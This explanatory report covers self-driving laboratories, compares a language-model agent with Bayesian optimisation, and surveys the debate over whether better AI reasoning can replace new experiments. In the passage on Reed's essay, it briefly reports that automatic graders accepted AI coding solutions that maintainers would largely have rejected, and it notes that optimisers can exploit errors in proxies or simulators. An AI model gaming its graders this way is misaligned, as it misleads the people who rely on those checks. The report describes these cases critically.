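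Ambiguous readings may be the hardest problem to automate, because the laboratory keeps running without detecting a problem. The chemist Susan Latturner told Chemistry World that the approach currently suits molecules better than inorganic solids. Changing a molecule's composition usually changes its crystal structure in an obvious way, while a solid can take in different atoms and look much the same in X-ray measurements. She said a knowledgeable person has to check what the laboratory made until software can account for this.

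Moving software to a new laboratory is also difficult. *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) says that early systems had a narrow scope, worked poorly with other equipment and relied on rules written by people.

### Language models against Bayesian optimisation

Qin and colleagues used their dye robot to compare standard Bayesian optimisation with an agent based on Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic. The agent could write and run its own analysis programs. The table shows how many mixtures each needed to match three target colours to within the instrument's error.

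| Target | Bayesian optimisation | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 |
| 3 | Not reached in 48 | 11 |

The agent beat the optimiser on every target, but each method had only one attempt per target, so luck may have contributed. The optimiser also began with 12 random mixtures, while the agent began with five of its own choosing, an equal mix of all the liquids and then each liquid alone. This shorter start could account for seven of the 11 fewer mixtures the agent needed on each of the first two targets.

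The agent also chose more suitable models. A dye's light absorption rises roughly in proportion to its concentration, at least in weak solutions, and the agent tried straight lines and simple curves, which need few measurements to fit. The Gaussian process assumed only that similar mixtures give similar results. A Bayesian optimiser with a better model of dyes might have done as well, but somebody would have had to supply that model. The agent inferred the relationship from the measurements, since its instructions called the quantities only x and y and did not mention colour.

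Earlier agents made less use of their results. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Gupta, Hartford and Liu shuffled the experimental results before showing them to language-model agents. The agents often chose the same experiments anyway, which suggests they relied on what they had learned in training. Claude Opus 5 could not have matched the colours by relying on its training, because it had no information about the subject.

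Hur and Lee prefer to combine the two approaches. In their proposed system, the language model suggests promising conditions from the scientific literature, but a statistical model takes in both the suggestions and the results. They also describe an existing method, LGBO, that limits how much a bad suggestion from the language model can harm the search.

The price of the language model is seldom an obstacle. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a campaign in which an agent attempted 44 computational tests of molecules. Using the models cost $13.01, or about 30 cents a test, far less than the price of a gene for a protein experiment. A person also sent the agent 24 messages.

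### Cheap measurements in place of costly ones

Software can also save money by choosing which measurement to make. Hur and Lee plan to do this in a laboratory that 3D-prints metal. To measure an alloy's tensile strength, engineers pull a specimen until it breaks. Measuring hardness, by pressing a hard point into the surface, is much quicker, and within one family of alloys, harder samples are usually stronger.

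If hardness and strength have a correlation of ρ, predicting strength from hardness leaves an error of

σ(error) = σ(strength) × √(1 − ρ²)

If hardness and tensile strength have a correlation of 0.9, the error in predicting strength from hardness is still 44% of the original spread in strength. The prediction is accurate enough to discard weak alloys but not to pick the best of several strong ones. The software would therefore accept a prediction when its uncertainty is low and order a tensile test when it is high. Suppose a hardness test costs $5 and a tensile test $200. Tensile tests on 100 alloys would cost $20,000, while hardness tests on all 100 and tensile tests on the 20 with the most uncertain predictions would cost $4,500.

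The prediction of strength from hardness fails when something affects one but not the other. For example, tiny pores inside printed metal can make it break early without changing its surface hardness. An optimiser that searches for high predicted strength may favour such samples, much as a robot's policy can exploit errors in its simulator. Hur and Lee have not yet reported results from their laboratory.

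The Ginkgo study illustrates the risk. GPT-5 learned mostly from reactions in 384-well plates, which allow fast testing but let in little oxygen. The researchers then made the most promising mixtures by hand in small tubes, where yields were several times higher. The table shows three of these mixtures.

| Mixture | Yield in plates (g per litre) | Yield in tubes (g per litre) | Cost in tubes ($ per gram) |
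|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest in tubes | 0.29 | 3.04 | 422 |
| Best balance of the two | 0.72 | 3.04 | 430 |
| Highest yield in plates | 0.78 | 2.77 | 466 |

The differences between tubes were close to the measurement error, and the two higher plate yields were very uncertain. But anyone choosing among the finalists by plate yield alone would have picked a mixture that cost 10% more per gram than the winner.

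## Whether better reasoning can replace new data

Software that chooses experiments well can reach the same result as random search with fewer experiments, typically about a sixth as many. Some people expect this trend to continue until a sufficiently intelligent system could work out most of what it needs from existing data. Others think knowledge of the physical world will keep depending on new experiments and practice, however good the reasoning becomes.

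### General relativity from a falling apple

*That Alien Message*, a 2008 short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, is a well-known statement of the optimistic view. In the story, stars start to flicker one at a time, sending about one bit a second to a version of humanity in which Einsteins are common. After six or seven weeks, people have 4,194,304 bits, which form a grid. After years of study, they conclude that it may be a picture of objects in a space with five dimensions. A second grid arrives ten years later and fits this theory, and a third shows how the objects accelerate.

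Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in what people observe. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. The theory would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", though "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis" compared with Newton's mechanics. He adds that the superintelligence might guess it from a single frame if it also saw a bent blade of grass.

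He accepts that one bit can't, on average, rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and that a repeated message adds nothing, but he thinks these limits are far above anything people have achieved. His standard is Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayes' rule that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express. A program k bits long gets a prior weight of about 2⁻ᵏ, so picking it out takes at least about k bits of evidence. A colour webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels has about 7.4 million bits, probably far more than it would take to write down the known laws of physics. But no real computer can carry out Solomonoff induction in full, and the bits help only if rival theories give them different probabilities.

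### What three frames can show

Calculating the acceleration of an apple or a planet takes at least three consecutive positions, so a video needs at least three frames to show it. At 30 frames per second, a falling apple moves about 1.1 cm further between the second and third frames than between the first and second. This difference is the only measure of acceleration that three frames provide, and converting it to metres per second squared requires the frame rate and the apple's real size.

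Near the Earth's surface, general relativity and Newton's theory give almost the same fall. The relative size of the difference is about

gR/c² = 9.8 × 6,370,000 / 300,000,000² ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰

where R is the Earth's radius in metres and c the speed of light. That is 7 parts in 10 billion, or about 1.4 nanometres over a 2 m fall. A webcam that shows the whole fall on 1,000 rows of pixels has pixels about 2 mm high, more than a million times larger. If the pixel errors were random, averaging them down to that level would take about two trillion frames, or more than 2,000 years of filming.

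Even that would not help, because the correction is nearly constant during the fall. An observer who assumed Newton's theory would fit a value of g that differed by 7 parts in 10 billion, and the theory would still match the video. The two theories therefore make the video equally probable, so by Bayes' rule the video does not change the odds between them.

### titotal's objections and the replies

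The computational physicist who blogs as titotal argues that Yudkowsky's passage is wrong or at least misleading. On titotal's reading, the superintelligence would assign a high probability to Newton's law of gravity after three frames, and a fairly high one to general relativity after one frame of an apple and one of grass. On a weaker reading, the superintelligence would only write the theory down as a possibility, which titotal finds uninteresting because a monkey at a typewriter could do the same.

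The objections to the stronger reading are convincing. The video shows that apples accelerate downwards, but not that masses attract each other. If two 0.1 kg apples floated freely half a metre apart, their attraction would move each one only about a nanometre in ten seconds. titotal gives a tenth of that distance, apparently because of an arithmetic error. A gentle breeze pushes an apple billions of times harder than this attraction does. Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kg, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts to measure such a force in the 1790s.

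Someone who saw two apples fall side by side without approaching each other might conclude that masses don't attract. They could explain the fall by supposing that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship, or that the ground pulls everything down equally. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple. In his theory, gravity also weakens with the square of the distance, but over a 2 m fall near the Earth's surface its strength changes by less than one part in a million.

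Defenders reply that the frames contain much more than the apple's motion. Shadows and water drops carry information about light, and grass could not exist without complicated chemistry. This is true, but a webcam records only three totals for each pixel, roughly the amounts of red, green and blue light, rather than the detailed spectra that helped physicists discover quantum theory.

titotal then reveals that both of the pictures in the post came from computer graphics, made by programs that contained neither theory of gravity. Defenders answer that somebody must have made the pictures, so a good theory also has to explain a world with people and computers in it. That reply gives the superintelligence more to reason about, but it makes the conclusion depend even more on its prior assumptions.

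Another dispute is about whether Newton's theory is simpler than general relativity. Some defenders say general relativity may be about as simple for a reasoner that knows the geometry of curved spaces well. titotal replies that Newton's law takes fewer symbols to write. Einstein's theory looks natural mainly to someone who already has the evidence about light and electricity that led to special relativity, his earlier theory of space and time.

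### Inventing a hypothesis and confirming it

Yudkowsky's sentence is about inventing a hypothesis, while most of titotal's objections are about confirming one. Inventing general relativity does not require measurements of gravity that contradict Newton. Bernhard Riemann worked out the necessary geometry in 1854, about 60 years before Einstein used it. The spaceship explanation also resembles Einstein's starting point, his 1907 realization that a person in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration. A reasoner with vast computing power might therefore have general relativity among its hypotheses after seeing three frames, or before seeing any.

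But being on the list does not by itself make a theory probable. Suppose general relativity takes 50 more bits to write down than Newton's theory. A simplicity prior then puts the odds against it at 2⁵⁰ to one (about a quadrillion to one), and observing a falling apple doesn't reduce them.

The long axis of Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) per century more than Newton's theory predicts from the known planets. In 1915, Einstein compared the 43 arcseconds predicted by general relativity with a measured value of 45 ± 5. If the errors follow a bell curve and nothing else affects the orbit, this measurement favours general relativity over Newton's theory by a factor of about 2⁵⁸, more than enough to overcome the prior favouring Newton's. But astronomers had proposed an unseen planet near the Sun that would have explained the same anomaly, and they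 had to search the sky to rule it out.

Reasoning can still help choose between explanations that fit the data equally well. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley found no sign that the Earth was moving through the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether by proposing that objects shrink in their direction of travel, just enough to hide the effect. Einstein's special relativity explained the result without an ether. Physicists eventually preferred Einstein's theory, though both theories fit the experiment's result equally well.

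### Could a language model have found relativity?

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees that Einstein had very little data to work from, but argues that a language model could have derived the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but could not have come up with them. He distinguishes induction (finding a rule from many cases), deduction (working out what a rule implies) and abduction (proposing a new explanation). He argues that language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction but have no mechanism for abduction. He suggests giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they could do something like Einstein's thought experiments.

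*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed training a model only on knowledge from before 1911 to test whether it could discover general relativity. An independent researcher has tried something similar with Machina Mirabilis, a model trained on text from before 1900. When given the evidence that later led Einstein to propose particles of light, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, but it mostly failed, usually imitating the old texts without connecting the physics.

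These failures are weak evidence about the best models, because far less text exists from before 1900 than developers normally use for training. Such tests can also make a model look better than it is. 张 reports that a model supposedly limited to pre-1930 knowledge could answer some questions about the 1950s, because old documents often have wrong dates. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose that a committee of experts choose the discovery and that the organisers remove all later knowledge from the training data.

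Invented worlds avoid this problem because nobody has written about them. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes five virtual worlds, each with about five hidden laws unlike those on Earth. An agent could experiment with three to six virtual instruments for up to 24 hours. In the chemistry world, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five laws and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the ecology, physics and genetics worlds, neither found more than three.

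Scores had risen sharply over the previous six months, but they overstate the models' ability because they count the best of three attempts and don't penalise wrong laws. Experiments in these worlds were quick and free, so where the agents failed, they probably needed better reasoning or a better choice of experiments rather than the capacity to run more of them.

### Ways to need fewer experiments

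*Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* makes a more practical case for reasoning. It belongs to the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It accepts that fast thinkers would have to wait for some results, as Amdahl's law implies, but argues that they could reduce the waiting in several ways:

- They could find the answer in old data.
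- They could find a faster test that is just as reliable.
- They could replace one slow, reliable test with many quick, less reliable ones.
- They could test many things at once and untangle the complicated results afterwards.
- They could build devices that speed up experiments, such as a single bacterium that makes every drug they want to try.
- They could skip the test and build something that works whichever of their best guesses is right.

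Only the first and last of these avoid new experiments. The others are ways of getting new data faster.

How well quick tests work depends partly on whether their errors are independent. Suppose a reliable test takes 30 days, while a quick one takes a day and gives the right answer 70% of the time. If 31 quick tests run in parallel and their errors are independent, the majority result will be right about 99% of the time. But if all 31 use mouse cells, and human cells react differently, they may all give the same wrong answer. In the GPT-5 protein experiments, repeating the plate tests would not have shown which mixture was cheapest in tubes.

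Building for several possible outcomes works when the extra parts are cheap and one of the guesses is right. An engineer can design a bridge for both soft and hard ground, but a doctor can't give a patient ten candidate drugs at once, because the wrong ones would also act on the patient.

Old data often contain more than people have extracted. The cell screens described earlier are an example, although even the most similar past experiments left much of the cells' response in a new experiment unexplained.

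### Checking the historical examples

According to the supplement, general relativity went untested on new data for eight years, and this didn't delay science. Einstein completed the theory in November 1915, and astronomers measured the bending of starlight during the eclipse of May 1919, three and a half years later. The gap is eight years only if counted from 1911, when Einstein first predicted how much the Sun would bend starlight.

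That earlier prediction weakens the example, because it was only about half the correct value. Rain spoiled an attempt to measure the bending in 1912, and the outbreak of war stopped a German expedition in 1914. A successful measurement would have contradicted Einstein. He corrected the value in 1915, before anyone had measured it, which supports the case for reasoning. But he could also check his work against Mercury's orbit. In 1913, he and Michele Besso had used an earlier version of the theory to calculate Mercury's extra motion and got only 18 arcseconds.

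The supplement is right that a measurement's age doesn't matter in Bayes' rule, so the anomaly in Mercury's orbit counted as evidence for general relativity even though astronomers had known about it since 1859. New data are still a useful safeguard against theories that people have adjusted to fit old results. Einstein also had more data than it seems, including a century of experiments with light, electricity and magnetism, and precise tests showing that different materials fall at the same rate.

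The supplement's example of building for several outcomes is the first GPS satellites, which it says had two clocks, only one of which allowed for relativity. The history is slightly different. In 1977, a GPS test satellite carried an atomic clock with a relativity correction that engineers could switch on. They first ran the clock for about 20 days with the correction off. General relativity predicted that the clock would gain 446.5 parts in a trillion, and they measured 442.5. The engineers had prepared for both outcomes but still did the experiment.

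The supplement also cites the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early and $300 million under its $3 billion budget. These figures are about right. The project began in 1990 with a target of 2005 and announced its completion in 2003. Most of the sequence came in a burst around 1999 and 2000. Faster machines and competition from a private company, Celera, contributed to the speed, so planning doesn't fully explain the early finish.

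The human genome sequence declared complete in 2003 lacked about 8% of the genome. Much of the missing part consists of long, nearly identical stretches. When a machine reads only short fragments, several arrangements of these stretches can fit the same data, and better analysis often can't determine which is right. Researchers filled the gaps in 2022 using instruments that read much longer pieces.

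### Amodei's five limits

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, takes a position between these extremes. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), imagines millions of AI systems that are smarter than Nobel Prize winners and think 10 to 100 times as fast as people. He suggests asking how much extra intelligence would help with a given task, much as an air force might ask whether it needs more pilots or more planes. He names five things that would limit such systems:

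- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells grow at their own pace, and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so small errors in measuring them grow exponentially.
- **People.** Laws, habits and ethics rule out some shortcuts.
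- **The laws of physics.** Nothing travels faster than light, for instance.

In chaotic systems, extra computing power may improve forecasts very little. If errors in a forecast double every day, measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. A faster computer using the same measurements would extend it by less, or not at all.

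Amodei expects intelligent systems to loosen all of these limits over time, except the laws of physics. They might learn from cells in a dish what now requires animal experiments, design a better particle accelerator, or improve clinical trials. He predicts that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

He bases his estimate on a small number of discoveries, about one a year, that he thinks account for more than half of all progress in biology. Many are new tools for measuring or changing living things. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many also don't depend on one another, so researchers could work on them in parallel. He therefore thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He doubts it could achieve a century's progress in one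 year, since too many experiments and pieces of equipment would have to work the first time.

His main example of a discovery that could have come sooner is CRISPR, a gene-editing tool adapted from a bacterial defence against viruses. Scientists first noticed the relevant DNA in the 1980s but did not turn it into an editing tool until about 25 years later. The history partly supports him. In 2005, researchers compared published sequences and found that pieces of this DNA matched viruses. Someone might have noticed this earlier, once enough sequences were available. But researchers needed further laboratory work to show that the system protects bacteria and to find all the parts it needs to cut DNA.

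Amodei also argues that better drugs would shorten clinical trials. A trial of a drug with an effect three times as large needs only a ninth as many patients. Recruiting them takes less time, but slow effects, such as those of a drug against ageing, still take just as long to appear.

Some readers think Amodei is too cautious. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, one reader doubts that anyone can be sure most of these limits are unavoidable. Another argues that human-like robots could speed up experiments at least tenfold, and that nanotechnology could do still more. More robots would help laboratories that are short of staff, but they would not make cells divide faster.

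### Learning methods that carry over to new tasks

AI systems might need less new data if they learned more from each example. Today's language models train on roughly 100,000 to a million times as many words as a person processes in a lifetime, according to a 2026 article by the research group Forethought. Forethought argues that AI systems could still learn most jobs quickly, because AI that takes over AI research would first invent better ways to learn.

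The argument depends on the difference between a trained network and a learning method. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero, the method DeepMind used to train its best chess player, also produced a Go player. The transformer, designed for text, also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved among hunters, but people can also use it to learn theoretical physics. Forethought therefore expects that a learning method developed on digital tasks would also work on physical ones.

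Forethought describes four ways to improve sample efficiency. Researchers could improve the training algorithms, let models learn more while they work, have AI generate extra training examples from real ones, or search for an entirely new approach. They could develop a method on some digital tasks and check whether it also worked on very different ones. If a method that worked for mathematics also helped a model learn a computer game and an old government database, it would have a good chance of working in a factory.

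The article then estimates that if 1,000 people in each job wore cameras and recorded their screens, they would collect more than 300 years of real experience in four months. At the Chinese prices for camera recordings given earlier, those 640,000 working hours would cost about $8 million per job, which would be affordable. Forethought expects some companies to refuse to share their data but guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of a rapid, self-reinforcing acceleration of AI research.

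This argument has gaps. Sample efficiency comes from prior assumptions that suit the task, so success on digital tasks is encouraging but doesn't guarantee success on tasks with friction, wear and long delays. No recording would last more than four months, however many people took part, so none would show how a repair holds up after five years. Recordings of people at work are also observations, so they may not show what would happen if a system acted differently. Most importantly, they contain what people already know how to do. An AI system could learn from a thousand recordings of biologists how to run an experiment, but not what a new experiment will find.

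### Skills that need practice

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that AI systems become good mainly at what they can practise, and that AI companies lack the data to let them practise most things. Coding is an exception because the code on the internet is itself the finished work. For most other jobs, the internet has only descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

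If no relevant data exist, a more efficient learner doesn't help. Some data can't exist in advance, such as how customers will react to a product that nobody has sold. Reed also doubts that simulations can fill the gap, because an AI can't check whether it is improving at a job it doesn't yet understand. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. On one coding test, the software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted.

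Reed and Forethought agree that AI needs data from the real world, but disagree about how quickly it could get that data. Forethought thinks that recordings made over a few months would be enough for a very efficient learner, while Reed thinks that AI would have to do the work itself, make mistakes and find out what customers accept. Reed's case is strongest for skills that depend on how people respond, and weaker for tasks such as repairing a pump, where a system can often tell at once whether it has succeeded.

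Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, also emphasise practice but are much more optimistic about where it will lead. They expect AI agents to gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from their own actions and the results. In their view, what AI can learn from human data in mathematics, coding and science "is rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, 2025). They predict that experience will "ultimately dwarf the scale of human data" (reported in TechTalks, *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?*, 2025).

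A program can play millions of simulated games a day, but a robot or a laboratory can collect experience only as fast as physical processes allow. Silver and Sutton could therefore be right about learning from experience while Reed is right about how long it takes.

### Mathematics and medicine in 2026

*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) points out that AI has advanced fastest where computers can easily check its answers, such as in code, mathematics, algorithm design and science that relies heavily on simulation. In May 2026, for example, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to 张, the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan told *Nature* that this was a real conceptual advance that introduced some small new abstractions, but that the proof still combined ideas already in the mathematical literature.

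Zitnik and colleagues (2026) write in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that each test in biomedicine is slow, costly and only partly informative, whereas in mathematics a system can generate huge numbers of candidate solutions and check each one almost instantly, at almost no cost.

Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is right. A system that checks 30,000 candidates has about a 95% chance of testing at least one right answer. If each check takes a second, the checks take just over eight hours in total. At $1,400 per result, as in the earlier protein example, they would cost $42 million.

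Unreliable tests make the difference larger. If a laboratory test gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, testing the 30,000 candidates produces about 3,000 false positives and only about three true ones. Each positive result multiplies the odds that a candidate is right by nine, so a candidate that starts with a 1 in 10,000 chance needs five positive results in a row, from tests with independent errors, to reach about 86%.

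Few autonomous research systems have had to deal with physical tests. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) surveyed such systems and found nine that completed the full cycle from hypothesis to result and back. For seven of them, a computer could check the results automatically. Only CAMEO, a 2020 materials system that did not use a language model, had its results confirmed by physical experiments.

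Better reasoning has removed many errors in theoretical work. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) describes a study in which researchers from Yale and elsewhere examined 250 AI answers marked wrong on physics tests. Only 12 contained genuine physics errors. Once the researchers had corrected the flawed questions, scores that had been as low as 30% rose to as much as 94%. The models now have little room to improve on these tests for questions that existing theory can answer.

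These results are not a clean test of the dispute, because answers in mathematics, unlike those in biology, are quick to check and follow from axioms that the system already has. A biological fact, such as whether a drug damages the liver, may not follow from anything people have recorded. Almost everyone in the debate would therefore have expected fast progress in mathematics, including Reed, who expects AI to do well at tasks that consist of text.

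### What each side would expect next

The positions lead to different predictions for the physical sciences and for practical work. Some of the predictions in the table are the writers' own, and others follow from their arguments.

| Position | What should happen next | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The supplement: reasoning can replace many experiments | AI finds important answers in old data, and later experiments confirm them; each discovery takes far fewer tests | Much better models need about as many tests as before |
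| Amodei: limits slow AI at first, then loosen | New laboratory tools arrive several times as often, and treatments follow after a delay | Ideas pile up for years while methods and trials stay as slow as they are now |
| Forethought: efficient learning carries over | Methods developed on digital tasks quickly teach robots and office agents unfamiliar jobs | Each new job still needs its own large dataset |
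| Reed: skills need practice in the world | Abilities stay uneven and improve mainly where companies put AI to work; AI companies buy data or enter industries themselves | A system trained almost entirely in data centres masters many physical and commercial jobs within months |
| Silver and Sutton: experience overtakes human data | Agents learn mostly from their own actions and surpass people in more fields | Progress stays tied to human examples |
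| Zahavy: language models can't invent new axioms | Larger language models keep failing tests like Hassabis's, and systems with simulated worlds do better | A language model trained only on old text proposes relativity and explains why |

A more direct test would keep the data fixed and change only the model. Researchers could give each new generation of models the same cell screens and ask them to predict the results of experiments that nobody had yet done. If the predictions kept improving, the old data had contained more information than earlier models could extract. If the predictions stopped improving but adding new screens still helped, either the old data lacked the needed information or none of the models could find it.
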